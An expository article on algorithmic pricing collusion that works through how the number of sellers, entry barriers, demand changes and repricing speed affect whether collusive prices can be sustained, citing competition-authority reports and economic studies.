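# How the number of competitors and entry barriers affect collusion between pricing algorithms

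## What collusion between pricing algorithms is and what makes it stable

Pricing algorithms are computer programs that set or recommend the price of a product, often based partly on competitors' prices. Some apply a fixed rule, such as matching the cheapest rival, while others learn from experience which prices earn the most. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 sellers used such programs to price roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon.

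Firms collude when they hold prices above the competitive level because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. In explicit collusion, they agree to do this beforehand. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes such a case in *Pricing algorithms* (2018), in which two sellers of posters and frames on Amazon's UK site agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, firms reach the same result without communicating, because each takes the others' likely reactions into account. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) that competition law generally prohibits explicit collusion but not tacit collusion, although consumers may pay just as much under either. Algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software reaches or sustains the high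 price, is therefore most troublesome when there is no agreement between people.

### Two sellers and one product

Suppose two sellers offer the same poster, which costs each of them €4 to supply. Every day 100 buyers arrive, each willing to pay up to €10. In this winner-takes-all market, they all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is €10. At that price they earn €600 a day, or €300 each. But a seller who drops to €9.90 serves all 100 buyers and earns €590. The additional €290 is the undercutting gain, the profit a seller adds by pricing below the collusive price before the rival responds. The rival can then drop to €9.80, and the undercutting ends only when both charge €4. At that price, charging more attracts no buyers and charging less loses money on every poster, so neither seller gains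 by changing its price. Economists call this outcome the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and its price is the competitive price.

Many studies instead use a logit market, in which the goods differ somewhat and a price cut wins only some of the rival's buyers. The competitive price is then above cost, because each seller keeps a few customers even when it charges more than its rival. But it is below the monopoly price, and sellers are still tempted to undercut each other.

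Repetition changes the outcome. Suppose each seller charges €10 as long as the other has always done so, and €4 forever after the first cut. An undercutter now earns €590 on one day and nothing afterwards, while a seller who holds the price earns €300 every day and has earned more by the end of the second day. Whether this deters a cut depends on how much the sellers value later profit. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, and collusion is stable only if δ exceeds some critical level.

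The same rule would support a price of €7 or €8.50. Bichler and colleagues refer to the folk theorem of repeated games, the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. So high prices are possible in theory, but the theorem doesn't determine which one, if any, the sellers will reach.

### High prices that are not collusion

In 2011 the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology textbook, reached $23 million on Amazon. According to the CMA, one seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the other seller's, and the other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, so each full round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%. The prices rose this far because the two rules were badly designed and had no upper limit. This was not collusion, because the threat of retaliation did not keep either price high.

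Learning software can also arrive at high prices by accident, for example if it stops experimenting before it discovers that cutting its price would raise profit. For this reason, the French and German competition authorities' *Algorithms and Competition* (2019) follows the economist Joseph Harrington in treating high prices as a result of collusion and identifying collusion by the firms' strategies, which must reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any price above the one-shot equilibrium that learning algorithms produce without instructions to do so. They can therefore report collusion even by programs that keep no record of past prices and so cannot make their prices depend on whether a rival has just cut its own.

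In a simulation, researchers can apply Harrington's criterion directly by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the other responds. If the rival does nothing, the first program keeps its gain from the cut, and programs that had learned better would not have kept the price high. If the rival reacts so strongly that the first program ends up worse off than before the cut, the threat of that reaction can keep the price high.

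However, a seller that answers a rival's price cut with its own may simply be competing rather than punishing the rival. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes replies that cost the punisher money from replies that do not. When one poster seller goes to €9.90, the other earns €580 that day by going to €9.80, so it would do this out of self-interest, as in any competitive market. Dropping straight to €4 earns nothing, so it makes sense only as a way to deter the next cut. Dorner therefore regards only costly punishment as strong evidence of an attempt to collude. Costless punishment can sometimes be enough to keep prices up, though, so some cases remain ambiguous and no simple test resolves them.

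### The software, and how researchers score it

Most of the simulation research uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, say the two prices charged yesterday, and each column for a price the program could charge today. The cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. Mostly the program picks the price with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries another at random. After each round it corrects the cell it has just used:

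new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, an old estimate of 1,000, a profit of 300 and a best next estimate of 1,000, the new estimate is 1,020. Q-learning suits pricing because it requires no knowledge of demand or of rivals' costs. Its drawback, as the CMA notes, is that it treats its environment as fixed, while a rival that is also learning keeps changing it. Bichler and colleagues also say there is little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much.

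A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table, which grows quickly as sellers are added, with a neural network, a layered mathematical function with adjustable weights fitted to training data. With ten possible prices and a memory of one round, the table has 1,000 cells for two sellers and a million for five. The network uses the situations in its training data to estimate the values of others.

Language-model pricing agents take instructions in words. The operator tells a large language model to set prices for profit and shows it past prices and results, and the model replies with the next price. It doesn't need a long period of trial and error in the market, because it can use what it learned about business from its training text. The wording of the instructions can affect the prices it sets.

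To compare outcomes across such different programs and markets, researchers use the profit gain Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of zero means competitive profit, and a Δ of one means full monopoly profit. In the poster market the competitive profit is €0 and the monopoly profit is €300 per seller, so two programs that each average €180 a day have Δ = 0.6. With a third seller, the monopoly profit per firm falls to €200, and the same Δ corresponds to €120 each. In a logit market, adding a seller also changes the competitive profit, so the same Δ with two and with four sellers need not mean the same prices. Δ measures only how high profits are, so a value of 0.6 may reflect punishment or poor learning.

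### Three meanings of "stable"

Much of the disagreement over algorithmic collusion comes from the word "stable", which writers use for at least three properties.

Collusion is sustainable if, given the threatened punishment, no firm gains by undercutting. This depends on incentives and can be worked out in theory. Emergence is whether firms or their programs actually reach such an arrangement from wherever they start. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt distinguish emergence from sustainability and observe that economists have studied emergence much less. Recovery is whether prices return to the collusive level after somebody has cut them, either on purpose or through a random experiment.

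An arrangement can have one of these properties and lack another. In theory, the rule "€4 for ever after the first cut" sustains €10 very well, since it is the harshest threat possible without selling at a loss. But it allows no recovery, because a single mistaken cut keeps both sellers at €4 permanently. Dorner also notes that this strategy, which game theorists call the grim trigger, deters cuts well but harms every seller if one happens anyway.

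The number of firms may affect each property differently. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and so has less incentive to hold the price. More sellers also have to arrive at the same price without communicating, which makes collusion harder to start even when the incentives would sustain it. Recovery is harder too, because more programs can start a price war with a stray experiment and more must return to the collusive price afterward. An algorithm that removes one of these difficulties may leave the others in place.

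### Whether algorithms make market structure matter less

In the classical view, collusion is a concern in markets with few firms and high entry barriers, meaning anything that makes it costly for a new seller to start competing. The OECD reasons that when there are more firms, they find it harder to settle on a common price and each gets a smaller share of the gains. It adds that without entry barriers, high profits attract newcomers who compete those profits away.

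In laboratory experiments with human subjects, markets with fewer firms also tend to be more collusive, but the reason is less clear. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a study of markets in which firms choose quantities, calls this a robust finding. However, its own experiment found no direct effect of group size on average output or profit, and it attributes the earlier pattern to changes in incentives or salience. If that is right, software that alters the incentives could also alter the effect of the number of firms.

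The OECD states the case against the classical view in its strongest form. It argues that the number of firms matters in traditional markets because fewer rivals are easier to coordinate with, watch and punish. In its view, algorithms collect and analyse data so fast that this number becomes less relevant, and having few firms is then "an important but not a necessary condition" for algorithmic collusion. In a mathematical annex, the OECD shows that if everyone sees every price and the delay before retaliation shrinks to zero, collusion is always sustainable, however many firms there are.

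In the poster market with ten sellers charging €10, each earns €60 a day. If rivals need a day to respond, a seller who undercuts them gains €530, almost nine days' collusive profit. If they respond within a minute and buyers arrive evenly round the clock, the gain shrinks to 37 cents. With two sellers it would be 20 cents. Both gains are tiny compared with the loss of all later profit, so the difference between two and ten sellers hardly matters.

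The OECD acknowledges that its calculation addresses only whether collusion can be sustained. It calls the model's assumptions strong and adds that firms may not reach a sustainable arrangement, because in an industry with many firms, each would rather stay outside and benefit from the others' high prices. In its summary table, the OECD therefore rates the effect of algorithms on collusion through the number of firms as ambiguous.

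The other authorities reach slightly different conclusions. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt think algorithms favour collusion in one respect, by making it easier to coordinate many firms, but consider the overall effect uncertain in advance and dependent on the market. The CMA accepts that collusion could occur in less concentrated markets, because algorithms can track more competitors and punish them faster. However, it tentatively concludes that algorithms are unlikely to bring sustained collusion to markets with very differentiated products, many competitors and low entry barriers. It sees the danger in marginal markets, already prone to collusion, where algorithms might be the "last piece of the puzzle". Three years later, in *Algorithms*, the CMA described collusion as an increasingly significant risk if more complex pricing algorithms come into use.

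The OECD and the French and German competition authorities all describe the net effect of algorithms on entry barriers as ambiguous. Algorithms may raise barriers, for example when an entrant lacks the data needed to price well, or when incumbents can spot a newcomer early and buy it or target the customers most likely to leave. They may also lower barriers, because online data make a market easier to assess from outside and even small retailers can now buy pricing software.

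Among legal scholars, Ezrachi and Stucke have pressed the concern hardest, in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*. They expect tacit collusion to become feasible with more participants than economists commonly assume. But they write that it will not affect most markets, and they look for it where there are few sellers, similar products and high entry barriers. They claim that algorithms will make some markets just outside this group susceptible too. On this view, tacit collusion becomes feasible in more markets, but market structure still determines which ones.

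Sceptics doubt that collusion would emerge in the first place. Ezrachi and Stucke quote the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, who say coordination problems are "hard to solve without communication", even in simple games. On this view, tacit collusion among three or more rivals is unlikely, whether people or programs set the prices. Ulrich Schwalbe, whom Dorner quotes, concluded in 2018 that algorithmic collusion seemed "far more difficult to achieve than legal scholars have often assumed", and that it was not a particularly relevant concern at the time. These claims are compatible with the OECD's limit result, because firms may have a strong incentive to maintain a high price once they reach it, but no way to reach it.

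Ezrachi and Stucke reply that American and European courts and enforcers have long found durable tacit collusion without any sign of communication. Their classic example is a petrol station in a remote town that follows the prices of its competitors across the street. The example shows that sellers can collude without communicating, but it comes from a market with only a handful of sellers, so we can infer little from it about markets with eight or ten.

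## The gain from undercutting as the number of firms rises

Each additional seller reduces the others' shares of the collusive profit, so every seller has more buyers to win by undercutting and less to lose from punishment. In a simple market, we can calculate how much harder this makes it to sustain collusion.

### A market with two to ten sellers

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares pricing programs with human subjects in a winner-takes-all market. In each round, 60 simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices between 0 and 5. Werner studied markets with two and three sellers, but the same arithmetic works for any number of sellers, n.

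At the monopoly price of 4, the sellers earn 240 together, or 240/n each. A seller that cuts its price to 3 serves all 60 buyers and earns 180, however many rivals it has. Cutting to 2 or 1 would earn only 120 or 60, so 3 is the best price for an undercutter. At the competitive price of 1, each seller earns 60/n. A seller that then raised its price to 2 would attract no buyers, and one that cut it to 0 would earn nothing.

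| Sellers (n) | Collusive profit each | Profit from cutting to 3 | Undercutting gain | Competitive profit each | Loss in each later round | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 180 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 80 | 180 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 60 | 180 | 120 | 15 | 45 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 48 | 180 | 132 | 12 | 36 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 24 | 180 | 156 | 6 | 18 | 0.90 |

If rivals respond to undercutting by charging 1 from then on, the undercutter loses the difference between collusive and competitive profit in each later round. Going from two sellers to four doubles the gain from undercutting and halves this loss per round. The gain equals two thirds of one round's loss with two sellers and almost nine rounds' loss with ten. In general, with n sellers, it equals n − 4/3 rounds' loss, so each additional seller adds one round.

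### The critical discount factor

The last column of the table gives the critical discount factor δ*, the lowest discount factor at which holding the collusive price is more profitable than undercutting. To derive it, suppose the sellers respond to any cut by charging the competitive price forever, as in the grim trigger strategy. A seller earns a profit of πC under collusion, πD in the round when it undercuts, and πN under competition.

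A seller that holds the price earns πC in every round, which is worth πC/(1 − δ) today. An undercutter earns πD once and πN in every later round, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Holding the price is at least as good if

πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ)

Rearranging gives

δ ≥ δ* = (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)

The numerator is the gain from undercutting, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in one later round. In Werner's market, the fraction is (180 − 240/n)/(180 − 60/n), which simplifies to (3n − 4)/(3n − 1).

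Werner set the discount factor δ at 0.95, so losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing δ/(1 − δ) = 19 today. The gain from undercutting is n − 4/3 times the loss per round, so at most 20 sellers can sustain the monopoly price.

The textbook version of this result assumes that prices can be cut by very small amounts. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives it for sellers with identical goods and costs. With a tiny price cut, one seller can then take practically the whole collusive profit instead of one nth of it. Afterwards it earns nothing, because the competitive price equals cost. The threshold is therefore δ* = 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. At δ = 0.95, the limit is again 20 sellers.

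If δ reflects only the interest rate, sellers can sustain collusion when the rate per period is at most 1/(n − 1). This maximum is 100% for two sellers, 50% for three and 11% for ten. A period is the time rivals take to respond, so faster responses lower the rate per period and allow more sellers to collude, as the OECD argued about algorithms. At δ = 0.99, up to 100 sellers can sustain collusion, and at 0.999, up to 1,000 can.

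The threshold also depends on how harsh the punishment is. Werner notes that this market has one-shot equilibria other than a price of 1. A price of 0 is one, because no seller can gain by raising its price alone. With two sellers, a price of 2 is another, because each earns 60 and would still earn 60 after cutting to 1. The δ* for two sellers is therefore 0.33, 0.40 or 0.50, depending on whether they punish with a price of 0, 1 or 2. Ten sellers need a δ of at least 0.87 even if they punish with a price of 0, so harsher punishment offsets only a little of the effect of having more sellers.

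So far every seller has had the same share and the same patience. If shares differ, the smallest seller is most tempted to undercut, and Ivaldi and colleagues show that it will collude only if its δ is at least 1 minus its share. Twenty equal sellers can collude at δ = 0.95, but three sellers with shares of 60%, 36% and 4% cannot, because the smallest needs a δ of 0.96. Ivaldi and colleagues are cautious about reading much into shares, though. When goods and costs are identical, nothing forces shares to be unequal, so unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, which are the more basic obstacle to collusion.

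The least patient seller can break up collusion in the same way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the grim trigger condition to predict how language-model pricing agents would behave if their patience differed. Two agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon settled at prices about 22% above the competitive level. When one had a short horizon instead, prices were only about 10% above it. A market with many sellers is more likely to include at least one that is too small or too impatient to keep its price high. The formula for identical sellers leaves this out, so it probably understates how much adding sellers weakens collusion in real markets.

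### When a price cut wins only some of the buyers

Many simulation studies use the logit market of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In this market, the share of potential buyers who choose seller i at price p_i is

exp((a − p_i)/μ) / [sum over all sellers j of exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here a is the quality of each product, μ measures how different the products are, and a₀ is the value of buying nothing. With the usual settings of a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, and a cost of 1 per unit, the monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2. Each seller then serves a quarter of the potential buyers, and the remaining quarter buy nothing. A single seller that undercuts does best by charging about 1.62, which wins it 60% of the potential buyers, whereas an undercutter in Werner's market wins all of them.

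The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of sellers. Profits are per seller and per 1,000 potential buyers, and the last column gives the thresholds from Werner's market for comparison.

| Sellers (n) | Competitive profit | Collusive profit | Profit from the best price cut | δ* in the logit market | δ* in Werner's market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 223 | 337 | 412 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
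| 3 | 120 | 250 | 374 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 82 | 201 | 355 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 62 | 169 | 343 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 28 | 98 | 314 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Calvano and colleagues put the two-seller threshold at about 40%, in line with the first row. For four sellers, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports the same competitive and monopoly profits. It also reports that a seller cutting its price to 1.50 would earn 340, while each rival's profit would fall to about 80.

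The threshold starts at almost the same level in both markets, but it rises much more slowly with the number of sellers in the logit market, where even 50 sellers could sustain the monopoly price at δ = 0.95. One reason is that when a seller undercuts in the logit market, its rivals keep some of their buyers, and together they keep more as their number grows. The profit from undercutting therefore falls from 412 with two sellers to 314 with ten, whereas it stays at 180 in Werner's market.

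The other reason is that the punishment gets harsher. In the logit market with two sellers, competitive profit is about two thirds of collusive profit, so a seller that triggers a price war still does fairly well. With four sellers it is only about 40%, because more competitors push the competitive price closer to cost. If it had stayed at two thirds, the threshold for four sellers would be about 0.69 instead of 0.56. In Werner's market, competitive profit is always a quarter of collusive profit.

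Sellers in a logit market can also collude at a price below the monopoly price. If four sellers charge a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, they get about two thirds of the extra profit available from collusion, and their threshold is 0.33, lower than the threshold at which two sellers can hold the full monopoly price. In the textbook market with identical goods and finely divisible prices, a lower collusive price doesn't reduce the threshold, because a seller that undercuts takes all of its rivals' profit at any price. So when products differ, additional sellers may lower the collusive price without ending collusion.

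How much this matters depends on how readily buyers switch between products. In *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*, Escrihuela-Villar (2026) calculated thresholds for two firms under a different demand function and found that they rise as the products become closer substitutes. This holds when firms compete in quantities, and also when they compete in prices, provided their costs are high enough for collusion to be worthwhile. Sellers of identical goods on an online marketplace are closer to Werner's market, and sellers of distinct brands are closer to the logit market.

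### Can more sellers make collusion easier?

Contrary to the standard view, Coleff and Rubbini (2025) show that, under broad conditions, the incentive to collude can rise with the number of firms, because competitive profit falls faster than collusive profit. They argue that this helps explain why some real cartels have many members.

The effect they describe appears in the logit market. Collusion adds 114 to each seller's profit when there are two sellers and 130 when there are three. But the gain from undercutting rises faster, from 75 to 124, so the critical discount factor goes up. The larger reward from collusion gives firms more reason to start colluding and may lead them to spend more on organising and policing a cartel, but it doesn't by itself stop a member from undercutting. The argument is therefore stronger for explicit cartels, which can organise their own policing, than for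 tacit collusion, which depends on incentives alone.

Capacity limits can reverse the usual effect. Brock and Scheinkman (1985), in *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that when each firm can produce only up to a fixed amount, adding firms can either raise or lower the highest price they can enforce. A new firm reduces each firm's share of the collusive profit, but it also makes a price war more damaging.

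We can see this in Werner's market if prices are finely divisible and each seller can serve at most 35 of the 60 buyers. Two sellers charging 4 earn 120 each. A seller that undercuts slightly earns only about 140, because it can serve only 35 buyers. But a price war also lowers profits only a little, to an average of 100, because a seller can always charge 4 and serve the 25 buyers its rival has no room for. The threshold is (140 − 120)/(140 − 100) = 0.50.

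With three sellers, any two can serve the whole market, so a price war drives profits to zero. Each seller earns 80 from colluding and 140 from undercutting, so the threshold discount factor is (140 − 80)/140 = 0.43, lower than with two sellers. A fourth seller raises the threshold to 0.57. At a discount factor of 0.45, the monopoly price could hold with three sellers but not with two.

Buyers would still be no better off with two sellers than with three competing ones, because with two, scarce capacity keeps the average price at about 3.33 even without collusion. The reversal also occurs only when capacity is tight. Once there are enough sellers to serve every buyer even if one drops out (three here), each additional seller makes collusion harder, as in the standard result.

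### Market size, growth and large orders

Market size does not directly affect the threshold. If every round in Werner's market had twice as many buyers, the collusive, competitive and undercutting profits would all double. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about the textbook formula, in which market size cancels out. Market size can still matter indirectly, for example if a larger market has room for more sellers.

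If sellers expect demand to grow at a rate g per period, later profits count for more, and sellers behave as if their discount factor were (1 + g)δ. In the textbook market with δ = 0.95, 2% growth per period raises the largest number of sellers that can collude from 20 to 32. A 2% decline per period reduces it from 20 to 14.

Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities and courts have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion instead. The two positions are compatible, because the calculation holds the number of sellers fixed and growing markets tend to attract new ones. Growth may therefore make collusion harder overall where entry barriers are low, but it is more likely to help incumbents collude where barriers are high, for instance because a newcomer would need a patent.

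A temporary jump in demand has the opposite effect to steady growth. Suppose one round brings k times the usual number of buyers, every later round is normal, and the sellers know this when they set their prices. The undercutting gain is then k times as large, but the punishment still costs only the usual profit. In the textbook market, sellers can hold the monopoly price in that round only if

k ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(n − 1))

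At δ = 0.95 the right-hand side is 19/(n − 1). Two sellers can hold the price when an order is up to 19 times the normal size, and five sellers can when it is up to 4.75 times. With ten sellers the limit is about 2.1, so an order three times the normal size makes undercutting worthwhile.

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) showed that when such an order arrives, sellers do better to lower the collusive price until undercutting is no longer profitable than to abandon collusion. For example, if ten sellers in the market of 60 buyers receive an order five times the normal size, they can sustain a price of about 1.69 for that round and go back to 4 afterwards. The 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, also shows that as the number of firms grows, they can hold the monopoly price over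 a smaller range of demand.

Rotemberg and Saloner contrast this with the common belief that price wars break out in recessions. They point out that price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s happened when demand was high, and that cement prices tended to fall when output rose. These examples fit their model, but people set the prices in those industries.

Swings in demand have a similar effect to a single large order. Ivaldi and colleagues analyse a version in which demand in each period is equally likely to be above or below average by the same proportion, and firms must resist undercutting when it is high. If the swings are 50% in each direction, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.50 to 0.60. At δ = 0.95, the largest number of sellers that can always hold the monopoly price falls from 20 to 13. Predictable cycles are worse for collusion than random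 swings, because a seller that undercuts at the peak knows the punishment will begin when there is less profit to lose.

Buyers can sometimes make undercutting more attractive. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion between suppliers. Each contract was then worth more to a supplier that undercut the others, and the suppliers had fewer chances to retaliate.

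Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning programs in a two-seller logit market with random changes in demand. The average profit gain Δ was 85% with constant demand, 80% with moderate changes and 70% with larger ones. The experiment only partly tests Rotemberg and Saloner's argument, because the programs set prices without seeing the current level of demand and so could not undercut selectively when it was high. The lower profits more likely came from the difficulty of learning from noisy results.

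### Whether firms reach the prices they could sustain

The critical discount factor measures whether firms can sustain collusion, not whether collusion will emerge. In *Structure, Conduct, and Contact*, a preliminary study of 40 food product categories in Israel, Eizenberg and Shilian (2019) estimate how buyers respond to prices, infer the firms' costs, and calculate the lowest discount factor that would support collusion. They treat the result as a measure of a market's potential for collusion, because firms that could sustain collusion may still compete.

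Competition is always possible because it is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If every rival will charge the competitive price whatever happens, a seller can do no better than charge it as well. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) counts the equilibria in a simplified logit market where two sellers remember one round and can choose only the competitive price, the monopoly price or the price halfway between. Even this market has 101 pairs of strategies that form an equilibrium at some discount factor. Of these, 28 lead mainly to the competitive price, 48 to the halfway price and 25 to the monopoly price. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, since learning programs may reach some equilibria far more often than others.

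Collusion between learning programs also weakens gradually rather than switching off at the threshold. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ in their two-seller market, the profit gain began to fall well before δ reached the threshold of about 0.40. At δ = 0.35 it was 16%, not much more than the 12% that rounding on their price grid could produce without collusion. This suggests that how far δ is above the threshold matters, and additional sellers reduce that distance even when they don't eliminate it. This evidence is imperfect because changing δ in a Q-learning program also changes how quickly it learns. Below a certain point, the profit gain even rose slightly as δ fell, which the incentive to undercut cannot explain.

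In Werner's experiment, the thresholds are 0.40 for two sellers and 0.63 for three. The discount factor is 0.95, well above both, so the monopoly price is sustainable in either market. If programs or people charge less with three sellers, it must be because they find collusion harder to reach or restore, or because they respond to the smaller gap between the discount factor and the threshold.

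## Detecting a price cut and punishing it

The calculations so far assume that sellers see every price cut and respond in the next round. When prices are hidden, sellers first have to work out that somebody has undercut them, which is harder when there are more sellers.

### Inferring a price cut from lost sales

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of information. Each firm can gain by secretly offering some buyers a discount, and those buyers learn to keep quiet because they lose the discount if rivals find out. Rivals therefore have to recognise a price-cutter by noticing that it is "getting business he would otherwise not obtain", which is hard because firms also lose customers by chance.

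Suppose a seller secretly cuts its price and takes 12 points of market share, an equal amount from each rival, and that each seller's share normally varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

| Sellers | Loss per rival | Chance of losing at least this much in an ordinary week | Weeks of sales data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 points | 1 in 30,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 points | 9% | 3 |
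| 13 | 1 point | 37% | 36 |

The last column shows how long a rival must average its sales before the loss is at least twice the remaining random variation. A single rival can tell within a week that something is wrong, while each of twelve rivals needs most of a year. Acting sooner is risky because a false accusation can start a costly price war (*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, 2016).

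The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a small seller's share usually swings by fewer points than a large seller's. If buyers choose independently, the typical swing with 13 sellers is about 1.6 points, and the wait is 11 weeks.

In one of Stigler's examples, there are 100 buyers, and nine in ten return to their usual seller. Whether there are three sellers or twenty, a price-cutter can take business worth 5% or 6% of its normal sales from each rival without arousing suspicion. But more sellers means more rivals to take business from, so its total undetected gain rises from about 12% of its sales with three sellers to about 50% with ten. If the other nine sellers pool their records, they can reduce this to 29%. The pooled records may be unreliable, though, because the price-cutter may be one of the firms supplying them.

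In this theory, Stigler gave the number of sellers the same weight as the number of buyers, how many of those buyers are new, and how much the firms differ in size. Among 345 American radio stations in 1961, advertising rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how firms can collude even though they can't distinguish cheating from a fall in demand. In the model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. They restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If the price falls below it, they all produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods and then start colluding again.

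In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Every price war begins because demand was low, and every firm knows this. The firms must fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, each could overproduce and blame the result on demand. Recurring price wars therefore sustain collusion in this model, although people often take them as a sign that it is failing. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and a price war lasts ten weeks, which produces about one war a year. These figures roughly match estimates for the American railroad cartel of the 1880s.

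Ivaldi and colleagues use a simpler version with two sellers of identical goods. Each sees only its own price and sales, and with probability μ demand disappears for one period. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. Extending their derivation to n sellers, collusion is sustainable only if

(1 − μ)δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

At δ = 0.95 a week, the earlier limit of 20 sellers falls to ten if demand fails in one week out of 20.

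With more sellers, each false alarm also has to trigger a longer price war. At the same 5% risk, the shortest price war that deters undercutting lasts two weeks with two sellers, seven weeks with five and 58 weeks with ten. Since demand fails after 20 weeks of collusion on average, ten sellers would spend about three quarters of their time in price wars.

### When software reads every price

Stigler made an exception for governments that open sealed bids in public. Everyone can see who offered what, so nobody can cut a price secretly. A price on a website is just as visible. Software can check all of a seller's rivals in minutes, and it can spot one low price among twenty as reliably as one among two. Detection therefore no longer depends on the number of sellers, and only their response time matters.

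Suppose the response takes L periods. In a winner-takes-all market with finely divisible prices, an undercutter earns practically the whole collusive profit π in each of those periods and nothing afterwards. This is worth π(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) today, while holding the price is worth π/(n(1 − δ)). Collusion is therefore sustainable if

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

which is the earlier one-period condition with δ^L in place of δ. The most sellers that can collude is 1/(1 − δ^L), rounded down. At δ = 0.95 a week this gives:

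| Delay before rivals respond | Most sellers that can collude |
|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 5 |
| 1 week | 20 |
| 1 day | 136 |
| 1 hour | 3,275 |

When the delay is short, halving it roughly doubles the number of sellers that can sustain collusion, and that number grows without limit as the delay shrinks, in line with the OECD's result. A market that could sustain collusion between two sellers when people reprice once a quarter could sustain it among more sellers than almost any real market contains if repricing were hourly. This is the strongest argument that the number of firms stops mattering, because fast repricing removes Stigler's detection problem and most of the gain from undercutting without requiring sellers to be more patient.

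Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, go further, arguing that fast algorithms make some collusion inevitable. In their model, two sellers each choose a rule that sets their price according to the other's. The rules respond almost instantly, but the sellers can replace them only occasionally. Suppose one seller's rule is always to charge the competitive price. The other does best to adopt a rule that matches the first seller's price, because the first seller can then raise both prices by raising its own when it next changes its rule. Permanent competition is therefore not an equilibrium, although it always is in the standard repeated game. The proof covers only two sellers, who can see each other's prices. With more sellers, one that still charged the competitive price could keep the others' prices down, so the same result would need a longer sequence of rule changes.

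### Prices that software cannot see

The argument from speed fails if sellers can hide their price cuts, which Stigler thought was practical only with large buyers. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each discount, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. He added that no one had yet found a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without any rival noticing.

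Personalised pricing may let a seller cut prices without rivals noticing. A shop can show a discount only to selected customers who have logged in, while a rival's software that visits the site as an ordinary shopper records the full price. If the chance of discovery falls to 1 in 100,000 per customer, a seller can give the discount to 1,000 people with a 1% risk of discovery.

Sellers can also compete through faster delivery or better quality without changing the posted price. Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms may disagree about what counts as undercutting even when everything is visible. For example, a Christmas promotion could breach the tacit understanding or be an accepted part of it.

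When price cuts are hidden, sellers have to rely on sales data again, so the number of sellers matters again. Suppose the seller that secretly gains 12 points of market share eventually faces a permanent price war that leaves no profit. With four sellers and δ = 0.95 a week, the secret cut is profitable only if rivals take at least 22 weeks to respond, and they need just three weeks of data to detect it. With 13 sellers, it is profitable if rivals take at least ten weeks, and they need 36 weeks of data, or 11 assuming smaller swings.

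Better forecasting could help sellers detect a secret price cut sooner. Dorner suggests that firms might need AI to estimate the demand their rivals face, so that they don't start a price war over a rival's reasonable response to a change in demand. If forecasts reduced the unexplained weekly swing from 3 points to 1, the wait with 13 sellers would fall from 36 weeks to four, and the secret cut would no longer be profitable. So algorithms can weaken the effect of the number of sellers even when prices are hidden, but only as far as they can predict sales.

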